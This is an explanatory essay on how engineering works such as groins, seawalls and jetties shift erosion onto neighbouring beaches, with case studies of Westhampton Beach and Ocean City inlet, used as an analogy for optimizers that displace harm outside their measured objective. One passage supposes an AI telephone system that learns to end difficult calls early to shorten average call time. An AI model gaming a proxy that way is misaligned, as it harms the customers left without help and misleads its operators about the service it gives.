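# Optimizers that push harm outside what they measure, with lessons from coastal engineering

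## How sand moves along a coast and how an objective leaves things out

An optimizer is a process that adjusts what it does to raise a score. It can be a computer program or a firm working towards a quarterly target. Developers produce most present-day AI systems by optimization. They choose a score and run a procedure that alters the system until the score improves. Hardly any score covers everything people care about. Harm to what it omits does not affect the score, so a change that improves the score may harm people or places that nobody is counting.

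Coastal engineers have dealt with a physical version of this problem for more than a century. Walls that held sand on one stretch of beach have kept it from reaching the next. The comparison between beaches and AI systems is an analogy rather than an established theory, and whether it holds depends on the details of both.

### Longshore transport and the sediment budget

Waves tend to reach a beach at an angle. When they break, they create a slow current along the shore and stir up sand, which the current carries away. This movement is called longshore transport. Its direction can change from day to day, but over a year the movements add up to a net flow in one direction. The side the sand comes from is called updrift, and the side it goes to is called downdrift.

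According to *Effects of Hard Structures on Sandy, Open-Ocean Coastlines* (2026), a review by the N.C. Coastal Resources Commission Science Panel, the net flow of sand near Kill Devil Hills and Nags Head ranges from 100,000 to 260,000 cubic yards a year (roughly 76,000 to 199,000 cubic metres). That is 27 to 71 dump truck loads a day. The panel consists of volunteer scientists and engineers who advise North Carolina's coastal regulator.

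A large flow does not in itself wear a beach away. A beach that receives 200,000 cubic metres a year and passes on 200,000 stays where it is. It erodes when less arrives than leaves, and engineers keep track of the difference with a sediment budget, an account of the sand entering, leaving and stored in a stretch of coast. The US Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency that designs shore-protection works, sets out the account for one stretch in a technical note, *CETN IV-15* (1999):

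sources − sinks − change in volume + sand placed − sand removed = residual

The sources include rivers, crumbling bluffs and longshore transport from updrift. The sinks include submarine canyons and longshore transport out of the far end. "Placed" and "removed" stand for what people do with dredgers and trucks. In a balanced account the residual is zero; anything else means that somebody has mismeasured a term or missed one. Where nobody adds or removes sand, the equation reduces to

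change in volume = sand in − sand out

A moderate storm drags sand off the beach into shallow water, and most of it comes back over the following days and months. A severe storm can push sand over the dunes into the interior of an island. That sand does not return to the beach, but it raises the island, which is how low barrier islands stay above a rising sea.

### Structures that trap sand

A groin is a wall built out from the beach to trap passing sand. It blocks part of the flow, so sand piles up on the updrift side and widens the beach there, while the beach on the other side receives less sand than before. Some groins are low or porous, which lets some sand pass over or through them. A terminal groin stands at the end of an island and is meant to hold sand that would otherwise be carried into an inlet. A jetty is typically five to ten times as long as a groin and reaches much deeper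 water. It is built to keep a shipping channel open, but it also blocks sand.

Breakwaters run parallel to the shore, some way out. They weaken the waves that reach the shore behind them, which reduces longshore transport there, so sand settles and the shoreline bulges seaward. That sand no longer reaches the shore further along. The Science Panel's June 2026 slides, *Report on the Effects of Hard Structures on Sandy, Open-Ocean Coastlines*, include the example of Presque Isle, a spit in Lake Erie where engineers installed breakwaters in 1986. By 2025 the shore downdrift had retreated about 1,000 feet (300 metres). The slides give no rate of retreat from before 1986, so they don't show how much of the retreat the breakwaters caused.

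Suppose that waves carry 300,000 cubic metres of sand a year along a coast, and that a new structure traps 60% of it. The beaches downdrift now receive 120,000 cubic metres, while the waves go on removing 300,000. The deficit is 180,000 cubic metres a year. To turn a volume into a retreat one needs the length of beach that supplies the missing sand and its active height, the vertical distance from the top of the dry beach down to the depth at which waves stop moving much sand. With 5 km of beach and an active height of 10 metres:

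180,000 ÷ (5,000 × 10) = 3.6 metres of retreat a year

If the same deficit is spread over 20 km, the shoreline retreats 0.9 metres a year. This is much harder to notice, because a typical American beach widens and narrows by about 15 metres between seasons. The Science Panel similarly says that groins cause concentrated, visible erosion right beside them, while a breakwater or a porous groin can spread an equal loss along a greater length of coast.

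### The one-line model

The shoreline does not retreat uniformly, so dividing by 5 km gives only an average. The French engineer Pelnard-Considère (1957) described the retreat better in *Essai de théorie de l'évolution des formes de rivage*, a paper for a June 1956 conference in Paris. Pelnard-Considère assumed that the beach keeps the same profile as it advances or retreats, so that a single line, the shoreline, describes it, which is why this is called the "one-line model".

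Larson, Hanson and Kraus (1987), in *Analytical Solutions of the One-Line Model of Shoreline Change*, give the derivation in a form that is easy to follow. Let y be the seaward position of the shoreline at distance x along the coast and at time t. Let Q be the rate of longshore transport and D the active height. Because waves neither create nor destroy sand, a stretch retreats wherever more leaves than enters:

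D ∂y/∂t = −∂Q/∂x

Transport depends on the angle at which breaking waves meet the local shoreline. For small angles it is proportional to that angle, which equals the angle of the waves to the original coast, α₀, less the slope the shoreline has since acquired:

Q ≈ 2Q₀(α₀ − ∂y/∂x)

Here Q₀ measures the power of the waves to move sand. Putting the second equation into the first gives

∂y/∂t = ε ∂²y/∂x², with ε = 2Q₀/D

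This is the diffusion equation, which also describes how heat spreads along a metal bar. Stronger waves increase ε, so the shoreline responds faster. A greater active height slows the response because more sand has to move for each metre of shoreline change.

Now put in a barrier that stops all the sand. Transport at the barrier is zero, which in this model means that the shoreline there must lie parallel to the wave crests. At distance x updrift of the barrier, the beach has advanced by

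y(x, t) = 2 tan α₀ [ √(εt/π) · exp(−x²/4εt) − (x/2) · erfc(x/(2√(εt))) ]

where erfc, the complementary error function, is a standard function that falls from 1 towards 0 as its argument grows. Downdrift the solution is the same with the sign reversed: a mirror image, with retreat in place of advance.

The erosion spreads because each stretch of shore supplies sand to the next. Just past the barrier, waves carry sand away and none arrives to replace it, so the shore retreats until it lies parallel to the wave crests. The waves there then stop moving sand along the shore, so the next stretch receives too little and retreats too. In the solution, both the depth and the length of the eroded area grow with the square root of time, so each is twice as large after four years as after one.

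The table applies the model to the earlier example. It assumes that waves break at an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to the original shore, which makes ε 300,000 square metres a year, and that the structure is long enough to keep trapping 60% of the sand throughout. Because the other 40% always gets past, the shoreline retreats 40% less than it would if the structure trapped all the sand, but the reach of the retreat is the same. The reach is Pelnard-Considère's practical limit, the distance beyond which the shoreline has barely moved.

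| Years since construction | Retreat beside the structure | Length of coast affected | Average retreat over that length | Sand missing (cubic metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 m | 1.7 km | 11 m | 180,000 |
| 4 | 74 m | 3.3 km | 22 m | 720,000 |
| 9 | 111 m | 5.0 km | 32 m | 1,620,000 |
| 25 | 185 m | 8.3 km | 54 m | 4,500,000 |

The figure of 3.6 metres a year over 5 km is an average for the first nine years. A house beside the structure would have lost land much faster than that, and a house 4 km away would have lost almost none for the first few years.

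The beach updrift of a structure eventually grows out to its tip, and sand starts to pass round the end. The time this takes is proportional to the square of the structure's length. With the same waves, a complete barrier 200 metres long would fill in about ten years and one of 400 metres in about forty. The flow of sand then recovers slowly. Pelnard-Considère calculated that only half of it gets past at twice the filling time and 70% at five times, so the beaches downdrift keep losing sand long after the trap looks full.

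The model assumes steady waves and small angles, although Larson and colleagues found that its accuracy suffers only when waves break at around 30 degrees. It does not hold in the sheltered water just behind a long structure, or for very short groins. Pelnard-Considère tested the theory on small-scale laboratory beaches and got a good match, but the comparison that Larson and colleagues reproduce is for the updrift side, where sand builds up. Confidence in the mirror image downdrift comes mostly from conservation of mass, and measurements have to come from particular coasts, such as the one downdrift of the groins at Westhampton Beach, New York.

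### What the North Carolina panel concluded

The Science Panel also relied on conservation of mass in August 2026, when it wrote that a structure that traps sand tends to increase erosion downdrift by as much as it reduces erosion in the project area. A few lines later, it wrote that the two are "always" equal. The panel inferred this from the physical law and had not added up measured gains and losses across many sites.

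The statement came during a dispute over North Carolina's ban on most permanent structures on its ocean beaches. Coastal Review (2026) reported that 32 oceanfront houses had collapsed in Rodanthe and Buxton since 2020 and that a bill to repeal the ban was waiting in a state Senate committee. (Its publisher, the North Carolina Coastal Federation, supports the panel's report.) At the August meeting one commissioner moved to endorse repeal, partly to leave room for new technology, but the motion failed six to four. Laura Moore, who chairs the panel, told the commission that it had reviewed the available technologies and saw nothing new coming. A better design would not help much, because the budget equation implies that any device that protects a beach by reducing the net flow of sand out of it also reduces the flow into the next beach, whatever the device's shape or material.

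Sand gains and losses are equal only if one counts all the sand, including what ends up offshore. *Coastal Erosion*, a National Academies Press chapter on the causes of shoreline change, separates two cases at inlets. Erosion downdrift balances the sand stored against an updrift jetty, so the coast as a whole has no net loss, but sand that dredgers take from the channel and dump in deep water is a net loss. Off Florida's east coast, that loss came to more than 56 million cubic yards, enough to widen the beach by about 25 feet along all 375 miles. Beaches near an inlet can therefore lose more sand than the protected beach gains.

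### Seawalls

A seawall, by contrast, stands along the back of the beach and protects what is behind it, and at first it may not interfere with passing sand. A revetment is a sloping version, usually made of loose rock. A wall set well back on a stable beach has little effect, but if the beach is eroding, the part in front of the wall disappears.

A seawall can eliminate an eroding beach even if it doesn't speed up the erosion. Without a wall, the beach and its dunes move landward, and the beach keeps roughly the same width. A wall fixes the landward edge in place while the seaward edge keeps moving inland, so the beach narrows until the water reaches the wall. The public then loses the beach, while the owners behind the wall keep their land.

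Dean (1986), in *Coastal Armoring*, checked common claims against seawalls using physical principles and the available laboratory and field data. The Army Corps prints Dean's verdicts in its engineering manual, *EM 1110-2-1100 (Part V)* (2003). Dean accepted that on an eroding coast the beach in front of a wall shrinks and neighbouring beaches come under more stress, because the walled land no longer contributes sand. Dean also accepted that a wall begins to act as a groin if it is left protruding as the shore retreats on either side. But Dean rated as "probably false" the claims that walls steepen the beach dramatically, greatly delay its recovery after storms or carry sand far offshore.

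There is some evidence of harm to neighbours, but not much. *EM 1110-2-1100 (Part V)* combines 14 field measurements taken in Florida after Hurricane Eloise with nine from small laboratory beaches, and they show extra erosion beside the walls. It gives two possible causes, sand trapped behind the wall and a groin effect where the wall sticks out. The Science Panel also cites a 2020 estimate by Dundas and Lewis, based on property prices, that protection is worth 13–22% of the land value to the property behind a structure, while unprotected neighbours lose 8%.

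So a groin moves erosion along the coast, and a seawall can cause erosion a few steps away, on a beach that the people who commissioned the wall were not trying to save. Any vocabulary meant to cover AI systems too needs to describe both effects.

### Objectives and what they omit

An objective is the quantity a system is built or trained to increase. A proxy is a measurable objective used in place of what people value. Suppose a water company installs an AI system to answer its telephones. The company wants customers to get their problems solved without a long wait, but that is hard to measure, so the developers train the system to shorten the average call. Shorter calls are the objective, and they are a proxy for what the company wants.

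The measured region is the set of places, people, times or qualities that the objective counts. Here it includes the minutes that customers spend on the line, but not whether the fault was fixed or what happens to anyone who is not on the phone to the company. For a groin, the measured region is the beach in the project area, while for a seawall it is the buildings behind the wall, which leaves out the beach directly in front. The region can also be limited in time. Economists commonly assess coastal projects over 30 years, the length of a mortgage, and the table above shows how much further the erosion can reach in year 25 than in year 4.

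Displaced harm is harm that falls outside the measured region because of actions taken to improve the score inside it. Suppose the telephone system learns to end difficult calls early. Average call length drops, but customers with unresolved bills go to the town's free advice office, where the queue grows. The extra hours people spend in that queue are displaced harm, even if nobody intended them, and they would not appear in the company's figures.

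The definition excludes ordinary failures inside the measured region, such as the system mishearing account numbers and its calls getting longer as a result. It also excludes harms outside the region that have another cause, such as an advice office that was already overrun because the council had cut its staff. Leaving something out of the objective doesn't always lead to harm, since shorter calls might simply mean quicker help. One theorem gives conditions, in a stylized model, under which optimizing a proxy far enough must leave people worse off, but a given system may not meet those conditions.

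Four questions then apply to any case, on a coast or in software:

- What did the objective measure, and where did the measured region end?
- What crossed the boundary? On a coast it is a shortage of sand. In the telephone example it is unfinished work.
- Who bore the cost, and did they have any share in the benefit?
- What shows that the intervention caused it?

The last question is usually the hardest, because it calls for a baseline against which to measure the change. Fort Fisher, a Civil War earthwork on the North Carolina coast, shows how a baseline can mislead. In 1995 the Army Corps finished a granite revetment to save what remained of the fort. It had predicted that the shore to the south would erode by an extra 1.6 feet a year. Two years later the Corps began adding sand to Kure Beach, updrift of the fort, and the shore to the south then grew for at least a decade. The Science Panel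 thinks the added sand is the likely reason, but a simple before-and-after comparison would make the revetment seem to have helped. A fair test would compare the actual shore with the shore as it would have been with the added sand but no revetment, which no one can observe.

Fort Fisher also bears on the third question. More than five miles of shore downdrift of the revetment were undeveloped state land, which was a major factor in the state's decision to build. If the predicted erosion had happened, it would have destroyed dunes but no houses. The same volume of sand can be worth much more to some people than to others, so the harm need not equal the benefit, even on a coast.

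Sand is conserved. An engineer who measures 180,000 cubic metres building up on one side of a groin knows, before anyone surveys the other side, that it has received that much less. Most harms from AI systems are not conserved. Traffic comes closer than most, because a car that an app directs off the motorway has to use another road. But time, trust and money can be lost altogether, or gained on both sides of a boundary at once. The water company cannot work out anything about the queue at the advice office from a two-minute fall in its average call time. The hours lost in that queue might exceed the time saved on calls or come to almost nothing, and somebody would have to count them at the advice office to find out.

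## The Westhampton Beach groins

Westhampton Beach is part of a barrier island, a long strip of sand just off the south shore of Long Island, about 90 miles (145 km) east of New York City. The island runs 24.6 km from Shinnecock Inlet in the east to Moriches Inlet in the west, and the net flow of sand is westward. In the 1960s the US Army Corps of Engineers began building a row of groins in the middle of the island. The beach between the groins grew while the beach to the west eroded, and in 1992 the sea broke through just past the last groin.

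### How the field came to stop at fifteen groins

A hurricane devastated these islands in 1938 and opened what is now Shinnecock Inlet. Another seven damaging storms followed by 1962, and the sea cut through one spot at Westhampton three times between 1938 and 1962. Congress authorized protection for the coast in July 1960, according to TriHamlet News' *Fire Island to Montauk Point Fact Sheet*. At Westhampton, the Corps planned to build up the beach and dunes with sand and to add up to 23 groins if they were needed to hold the sand.

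An earlier version of the plan relied on sand alone. Tanski's *Westhampton Beach*, the report of a 1988 workshop of seven coastal experts with no local ties, says the Corps meant to watch how well the sand stayed in place. If it needed groins, it would build the first one beside Moriches Inlet and work eastwards. That way, the beach just downdrift of each new groin would already have groins. But local people doubted that the sand would last and worried about the cost of replacing it. According to *EM 1110-2-1100 (Part V)*, after a storm breached the island in 1962, Suffolk County and others persuaded the Corps to build from east to west instead.

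The Corps built 11 groins in 1965–66 along 3.8 km of shore. Each is a rock wall 146 metres long, about 400 metres from the next. The spaces between them, called compartments, were supposed to be filled with sand when the groins were built, but local money ran short and the Corps left them empty. Erosion increased to the west. One storm in 1968 took more than 560,000 cubic metres of sand from 1.8 km of beach beyond the eleventh groin. In 1969–70 the Corps added four groins there, along another 1.8 km, and placed about 1.45 million cubic metres of sand with them.

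A third stage would have put six more groins along the next 2.9 km, but nobody built it. Accounts differ on why. The East Hampton Star's *Engineers Consider Massive Armoring Plan* credits the county executive, John Klein, and others who thought the shoreline should be free to shift, while *A Case Study in the Effects of Coastal Engineering Structures* blames a lack of money. The field ended 5 km short of Moriches Inlet, with houses on the beach beyond the last groin.

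### What the surveys measured

In *Functioning of Groins at Westhampton Beach, Long Island, New York*, Nersesian, Kraus and Carson (1992) compared ten beach surveys made between 1962 and 1991 and added shorelines from seven sets of aerial photographs. All three worked for the Corps, which by then was defending a lawsuit over the groins.

From 1962 to 1989, the shoreline between the first 11 groins moved 70 to 100 metres seaward, advancing most at the updrift end. Wind blew some of the trapped sand into a new line of dunes. By 1991, the 14 compartments had gained about 1.8 million cubic metres of sand above sea level, and storms had significantly damaged only one compartment.

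Between 1962 and 1975, the shoreline west of the last groin retreated by at most 1.9 metres a year. From 1975 to 1989, it retreated by about 6.5 metres a year (about 90 metres in total) at a point 370 metres past the groin, and by about 5 metres a year further west.

Pelnard-Considère's model predicts that the retreat beside a barrier is fastest at first and then slows, so it seems odd that the rate tripled a decade after the first groins were built. One likely reason is that the end of the field had moved. Until 1969, the place that later lost 6.5 metres a year was more than 2 km from the nearest groin. The sand placed in 1969–70 may also have delayed the damage. Participants in the workshop thought that the sand in the western compartments in 1988 was too coarse to be the original fill. If that fill had washed out, much of it would have gone west and fed the beach there for some years.

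This beach, too, was eroding before the groins were built. Tanski gives a typical long-term retreat of about 0.5 metres a year, and up to 2.1 metres a year in places after Shinnecock Inlet opened. The groins therefore did not cause all of the 6.5 metres a year. But that is about three times the highest earlier rate, and it occurred where a shortage of sand should have had the greatest effect.

### Why the gains and losses do not balance

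Nersesian and colleagues measured a loss of 315,200 cubic metres west of the last groin. That is about a sixth of the gain among the groins, but the two totals are not comparable because the gain built up over 29 years and the loss over only 12. On an annual average, the gain was still larger, at about 62,000 cubic metres compared with a loss of 26,000.

The calculation also covers only part of the downdrift coast. It includes the planned compartments that the Corps never built but leaves out the last 2 km or so before Moriches Inlet and everything beyond the inlet.

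Depth probably matters more, because both volumes include only sand above sea level, and most of the sand that moves along a coast is under water. If the shoreline retreats 5 metres a year along 2.9 km, and the beach has an active height of 10 metres, as in the earlier example, the beach loses 145,000 cubic metres a year, more than five times the measured loss. The measured gain among the groins is too low for the same reason.

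According to a sediment budget prepared for the Corps in 1985, which Tanski cites, the groin section gained about 4.4 million cubic metres of sand between 1967 and 1979. Subtracting the 1.45 million cubic metres of fill that the Corps brought in leaves roughly 240,000 a year taken from the natural flow. Nersesian and colleagues put the net flow at 300,000 cubic metres a year, but the workshop put it at only 150,000 to 230,000, which would mean the groins trapped more sand than was passing. Either one of these numbers is wrong or sand was also coming ashore from deeper water, as some geologists have proposed.

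The surveys show where the beach grew and where it shrank, but they can't confirm that the gains equaled the losses. The case that the groins caused the erosion rests on its location and timing, and on the fact that sand trapped by the groins can't reach the next beach.

### The storm of December 1992

By 1988 the sea was washing over the worst mile of beach west of the groins five or six times a year. The workshop warned that if nobody acted, that part of the island would keep narrowing and the sea would break through more often. The federal and state governments had already proposed adding $124 million of sand over 50 years. New York's Secretary of State rejected the plan in 1987, partly because it offered the public little benefit and no access to the beach. Local opposition had also delayed it.

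A four-day storm in December 1992 cut two inlets through the island. In *Little Pikes Inlet, Westhampton, New York*, Terchunian and Merkert (1995) used aerial photographs to trace what happened to each. Pikes Inlet opened about 1.4 km west of the last groin. It was shallow and had closed by early February, partly because sand drifted into it and partly because the Corps added dredged sand. Little Pikes Inlet opened only 300 metres from the groin and was initially about 30 metres wide. It grew by up to 35 metres a day, until the gap along the island's only road was 1.5 km wide. The Corps closed it in the autumn of 1993 with 1.15 million cubic metres of sand and a wall of steel sheets.

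The same storm made two openings in the island, and the one closer to the groins grew while the other filled in. This difference fits a mechanism the workshop had described, in which sand that got past the last groin travelled along an underwater bar and rejoined the shore about 1.6 km further on, so the beach in between received very little. But the groins may not explain the whole difference, because Little Pikes Inlet was also straighter and much deeper, and strong tidal currents kept scouring its sides.

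Counts of the houses lost vary. In *Coastal storm splits an island and brings communities together*, an article for the Corps, Castagna (2022) quotes a Corps staff member who said 80 were under water. The East Hampton Star reports that more than 100 were destroyed, and some counts reach about 200. The island had breached before any groins were built, so a storm like this might have broken through somewhere anyway, but the breach occurred on the beach starved of sand and not behind the groins.

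### The settlement and thirty years of sand

Homeowners west of the groins first sued in 1982, and by 1994 their claim had reached $200 million. They settled with the Corps, New York State and Suffolk County that December. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Yorkers Sue Over Sandless Beaches* reports that the governments guaranteed a beach able to withstand severe storms for 30 years. The owners could rebuild their houses, and their new village, West Hampton Dunes, received $2 million. In return, the public gained access to the beach.

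The Corps shortened the two westernmost groins and used the rock to build another short one, according to MiraCosta College's geology guide *The Westhampton Beach Disaster*. It also placed sand among and west of the groins, and finished this work in December 1997. The commitment to maintain the beach runs from 1997 to 2027.

So far the beach has held. Bocamazo, Grosskopf and Buonuiato (2011), in *Beach Nourishment, Shoreline Change, and Dune Growth at Westhampton Beach, New York*, found a stable shoreline and growing dunes. The project area was losing about 138,000 cubic metres of sand a year, less than the 200,000 the Corps had forecast in the 1980s. The Corps was replacing the loss every few years. Bocamazo, a Corps engineer who spent 27 years on the project, later told Castagna that the dunes had prevented an estimated $107 million of damage during Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

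This protection depends on repeated deliveries of sand. By late 2014 the Corps and the state had spent $39 million on 4.6 million cubic metres of sand and on altering the groins, according to Newsday's *West Hampton Dunes beach renourishment project on track for December completion*. Dan's Papers' *Dune Road Dredging Complete* (2020) reports that the next round cost $22.3 million for about 920,000 cubic metres. For the winter of 2024–25 the Corps awarded a $41.2 million contract, according to DredgeWire's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Awards $41.2 Million Contract to Weeks Marine* (2024). The contractor placed about 970,000 cubic metres. The three sums total more than $100 million before adjusting for inflation, and the cost per cubic metre rose from about $24 to $42 between the last two rounds.

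The cost is higher partly because the sand now comes from further away. Wright (2024), in *Beach Nourishment Projects Will Get Underway December 1*, reports that the rebuilding in the 1990s took 3.4 million cubic metres from the seabed directly offshore and left a basin 6 metres deep. The basin still hasn't refilled, and fishermen describe it as a dead zone. This damage is also displaced harm, caused by the repair.

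The guarantee has about a year left, and maintenance is passing to the wider Fire Island to Montauk Point project, which covers 83 miles of coast. Chayes (2026), in *Pacts finalized for next phase of 83-mile Fire Island to Montauk Point*, reports that New York finalized six cost-sharing contracts in July for work that should last 30 to 50 years. The Corps will decide when to place sand based on when dredgers are available. The federal government paid for the latest round in full, but it will pay half the cost of future rounds and its partners will pay the rest.

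A storm in late September 2026 then damaged the wider project. Lewis (2026) reported in *New York asks Army Corps of Engineers to make emergency repairs* that state officials had warned that another major storm could make parts of it fail. Most of the losses Lewis lists are on other beaches, including one just west of Shinnecock Inlet. From 2027, the homeowners, who in 1994 won a promise of sand from the parties they blamed for the erosion, will share a budget with everyone else on that coast.

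### Whether finishing the field would have prevented the damage

Nersesian and colleagues attribute the erosion to the decision to stop building, "and not engineering miscalculation". They add that critics usually ignore how well the groins protected the beach between them. The second point is hard to dispute, because the sea had repeatedly cut through that part of the island and stopped doing so after the groins were built.

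The argument about unfinished work is weaker. By 1970 the Corps had extended the field once in response to erosion at its western end, and the erosion had reappeared farther west. Every field of groins has an end, and six more groins would have moved the end of this one 2.9 km closer to Moriches Inlet, still about 2 km short of it.

If the groin field had extended all the way to the inlet, no beach on the same island would have been downdrift of it. The next beach is across the inlet on Fire Island, and the workshop warned that more groins could worsen erosion there unless somebody moved sand across. It expected the extra effect to be small, because the inlet's jetties were probably already pushing more sand offshore than the groins would. The engineers may be right that a complete field would have saved the houses at West Hampton Dunes, but whether it would have done so without harming anyone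 else depends on moving sand across the inlet, which nobody had arranged.

Two changes to the design address the problem more directly. One is to fill the compartments with sand when the groins are built, because empty compartments take sand from the natural flow until they are full. The workshop thought that the field and the widened beach just east of it held 3.8 to 5.4 million cubic metres, which is 13 to 18 years of the entire net flow even at the higher estimate of 300,000 cubic metres a year. If the Corps had brought that sand from elsewhere, the compartments would have taken much less from the natural flow. The Corps would also have had to keep replacing sand that washed out, as the apparent loss of the 1969–70 fill suggests.

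The other is tapering, making the groins progressively shorter and lower towards the downdrift end. With groins of equal length, the shoreline shifts abruptly landward after the last one, and sand passing its tip stays offshore for some distance. In a tapered field the shoreline shifts landward in stages and more sand passes close to the beach, but the beach behind the shortened groins is narrower. In 1988 the workshop's participants thought the idea sound but knew of nowhere that had shortened groins this way. The Corps did it in 1997 and the beach has been stable since, but millions of cubic metres of new sand arrived with the change, so nobody can tell how much the taper contributed.

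Some critics do see a miscalculation. MiraCosta College calls the groins too long and too close together, and the Corps eventually shortened two of them. Nersesian and colleagues recommend filling and tapering, and advise against starting a groin project if there is doubt that it can be finished promptly. That advice undercuts their defence, because this plan needed money from several governments over many years, and the Corps went ahead with the first 11 groins even though the sand for them had not been paid for. Engineers have to consider the risk that funding will stop if their design would then harm the neighbours.

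### How much coast to count

| Area counted | What it adds to the account | Verdict on the groins |
|---|---|---|
| The groin field (5.6 km) | A wider beach, new dunes and little storm damage | Clear success |
| The field and the beach to Moriches Inlet (10.6 km) | Faster retreat, two breaches and at least 80 houses lost | Depends on how one values land, houses and public money |
| Also the mainland around Moriches Bay | Higher tides and more flooding while a breach is open | Worse |
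| Also the east end of Fire Island | Less sand arriving from the east | Worse, by an unknown amount |

On property values alone, the groins might have been a net benefit even over 10.6 km. Assessments from 1984 put the land and buildings west of the field at about $25 million, and those behind it and to its east at $144 million. If the sea would otherwise have taken a fifth of the protected property, the groins could have destroyed everything to the west and still saved more than they destroyed. This comparison leaves out fairness to the people who lost their homes and the cost of the sand since. McGraw Hill's *Coastal Management Strategies in the Development Of Suburban Communities on Barrier Islands* criticizes that spending because it prepared the beach for more than 100 additional houses. Some of the damage that the dunes prevented in 2012 would therefore have been to houses that the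 settlement had allowed people to build.

The risk on the mainland fell on people who had no property on the beach. An earlier breach, beside Moriches Inlet in 1980, increased the bay's tidal range by 41%, and a model predicted an increase of 60 to 65% for a large breach nearer the groins. Homes in flood-prone areas around the bay were assessed at about $275 million. One benefit was that shellfish production in the bay rose while the 1992 inlet was open, according to MiraCosta College.

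The groins' effect on Fire Island is harder to judge. The island's east end was short of about 76,000 cubic metres of sand a year between 1934 and 1974, but most of that period came before the groins, and the jetties at Moriches Inlet date from the early 1950s. *EM 1110-2-1100 (Part V)* attributes the shortage to the two inlets and the groins together, without saying how much each contributed. Owners on Fire Island also sued the Corps.

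The date of an assessment matters as much as the length of coast it covers. In 1975, an inspector could have found that the beach west of the last groin had been retreating by no more than 1.9 metres a year, within the range recorded before the Corps built anything.

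## Jetties and sand bypassing at Ocean City and Indian River inlets

Ocean City is a resort at the southern end of Fenwick Island, on the Atlantic coast of Maryland. Until 1933 Fenwick Island and its southern neighbour, Assateague, formed a single barrier island. On 25 August that year a hurricane cut through it just south of the town. Congress had already authorized an inlet for commercial boats about 8 km further south, but decided to keep the one the storm had made. Work on the north jetty began in September, and both jetties were complete by 1935.

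The jetties were meant to give boats a usable channel, and they did. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Sediment in Motion at Ocean City*, the local fishing industry flourished, and people at first overlooked the effect on Assateague. Longshore transport here runs mainly south, so sand built up on the Ocean City side of the inlet and less reached Assateague. By the late 1970s, the shore just south of the inlet had retreated about 500 metres. A map of shorelines from 1849 to 1980 on the US Geological Survey's page *Fenwick Island* shows how far out of line the two islands had become.

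### Where Assateague's sand went

In *Littoral Impact of Ocean City Inlet, Maryland, USA* (1996), Rosati and Ebersole, who both worked for the Corps, used shorelines going back to 1850 to work out how much of this retreat was new. In the eight decades before the inlet opened, the ocean shore of Assateague retreated by an average of 1.5 metres a year along the 14.2 km they studied. From then until 1996 it retreated by 2.9 metres a year, not counting the effect of sand that dredgers had added.

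The standard deviations are 1.7 and 2.7 metres a year, about as large as the averages. Rosati and Ebersole calculated the shoreline's position every 50 metres, so much of this spread reflects differences between places, as we would expect from the one-line model. At the average rate of 2.9 metres a year, the shoreline would retreat about 180 metres in 63 years, far less than the 500 metres lost near the inlet. But the spread also means that parts of the island were probably retreating by 3 metres a year before the inlet existed, so a high rate at one spot is weak evidence about the cause.

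Compared with the trend before 1933, Assateague had lost an extra 9.8 to 10.4 million cubic metres of sand by 1996, while Fenwick Island had gained only 1.6 to 3.0 million. Most of the missing sand was in the inlet itself. The outgoing tide drops sand in a mound off the mouth, called the ebb shoal, and the incoming tide carries some into the bay, where it forms a flood shoal. Rosati and Ebersole added up these deposits and subtracted the sand that had not come from the neighbouring beaches.

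| Millions of cubic metres, 1933–96 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ebb shoal | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Flood shoal | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Sand that settled in the channel | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Less: sand from the storm's original cut | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Less: added sand that washed in from Fenwick Island | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Taken from neighbouring beaches | 10.8 | 15.6 |

To find how far the damage reached, they compared points at equal distances on either side of the inlet. If f(x) is the change in volume at distance x to the south, and f(−x) the change at the same distance to the north, then

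even part = [f(x) + f(−x)] ÷ 2

odd part = [f(x) − f(−x)] ÷ 2

The even part is the change common to both sides of the inlet, such as erosion from rising seas and sand lost to the shoals. The odd part is sand gained on one side and lost on the other. The odd part fell to zero about 8 km from the inlet, while the even part levelled off at about 13 km. But Rosati and Ebersole could account for at most 10.8 million cubic metres of losses within 14.2 km, where their data ended. That barely reaches the lowest estimate of the sand lost to the inlet, so they concluded that its influence probably extended further.

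By 1996 Fenwick Island, where Ocean City is located, had received 8.1 million cubic metres of documented beach fill. Assateague, the island the resort was depriving of sand, had received 0.9 million. Ocean City had a stronger claim to replacement sand because it has hotels and houses behind its beach, whereas Assateague is largely undeveloped parkland.

### What the storm did and what the jetties did

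Rosati and Ebersole estimate that the storm removed between 0.43 and 0.97 million cubic metres of sand when it cut through the island. The inlet stayed open and went on to take more than ten times as much from the beaches.

That doesn't show how much of the erosion the jetties caused, because inlets without jetties also trap sand. Galgano (2013) reports that inlets influence 70% of the barrier beaches on the mid-Atlantic coast and cites several studies that attribute most of the erosion on East Coast barrier islands to inlets. Chincoteague, a natural inlet at the other end of Assateague, traps a large volume of sand. Erosion extends 30 to 40 km below some natural inlets. Assateague would have eroded even if the 1933 inlet had stayed open unaided.

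The 1933 inlet might not have stayed open, though. In February 1920 a storm had opened another gap, Sinepuxent Inlet, 4.8 km south of the present one. It drifted about 0.8 km down the coast, and another storm closed it in May 1928. One inlet is weak evidence of what another would have done. But if the 1933 inlet had also lasted eight years, it would have had about an eighth of the time to collect sand.

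Between 1995 and 2002, after allowing for dredging, the ebb shoal grew by about 13,000 cubic metres a year. Between 2004 and 2008 it grew by 109,000 a year, and Smith, Reed and Delwiche (2016), in *The Atlantic Coast of Maryland, Sediment Budget Update*, cite earlier work that linked the shoal's expansion to repairs on the outer part of the south jetty. Growth slowed to 25,000 a year in 2008–13. These changes are some evidence that altering a jetty can affect how fast the shoal grows, but three periods are too few to rule out a run of unusual weather as the cause.

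In 1985, engineers modified the same jetty for the opposite purpose, to keep sand on Assateague. Studies in the 1970s had found that some sand was travelling north along the tip of the island and into the channel. The south jetty was low and leaky enough to let it through, so the engineers raised and tightened it and added three small breakwaters.

The baseline has problems too. Ocean City had groins from 1922 that were already holding back sand, and Rosati and Ebersole's estimate of the inlet's reach includes the groins' effect. Sinepuxent Inlet, within the stretch of shore they measured, was open for eight of the thirteen years before the hurricane and may have raised the "before" rate. If so, the comparison understates the later inlet's effect.

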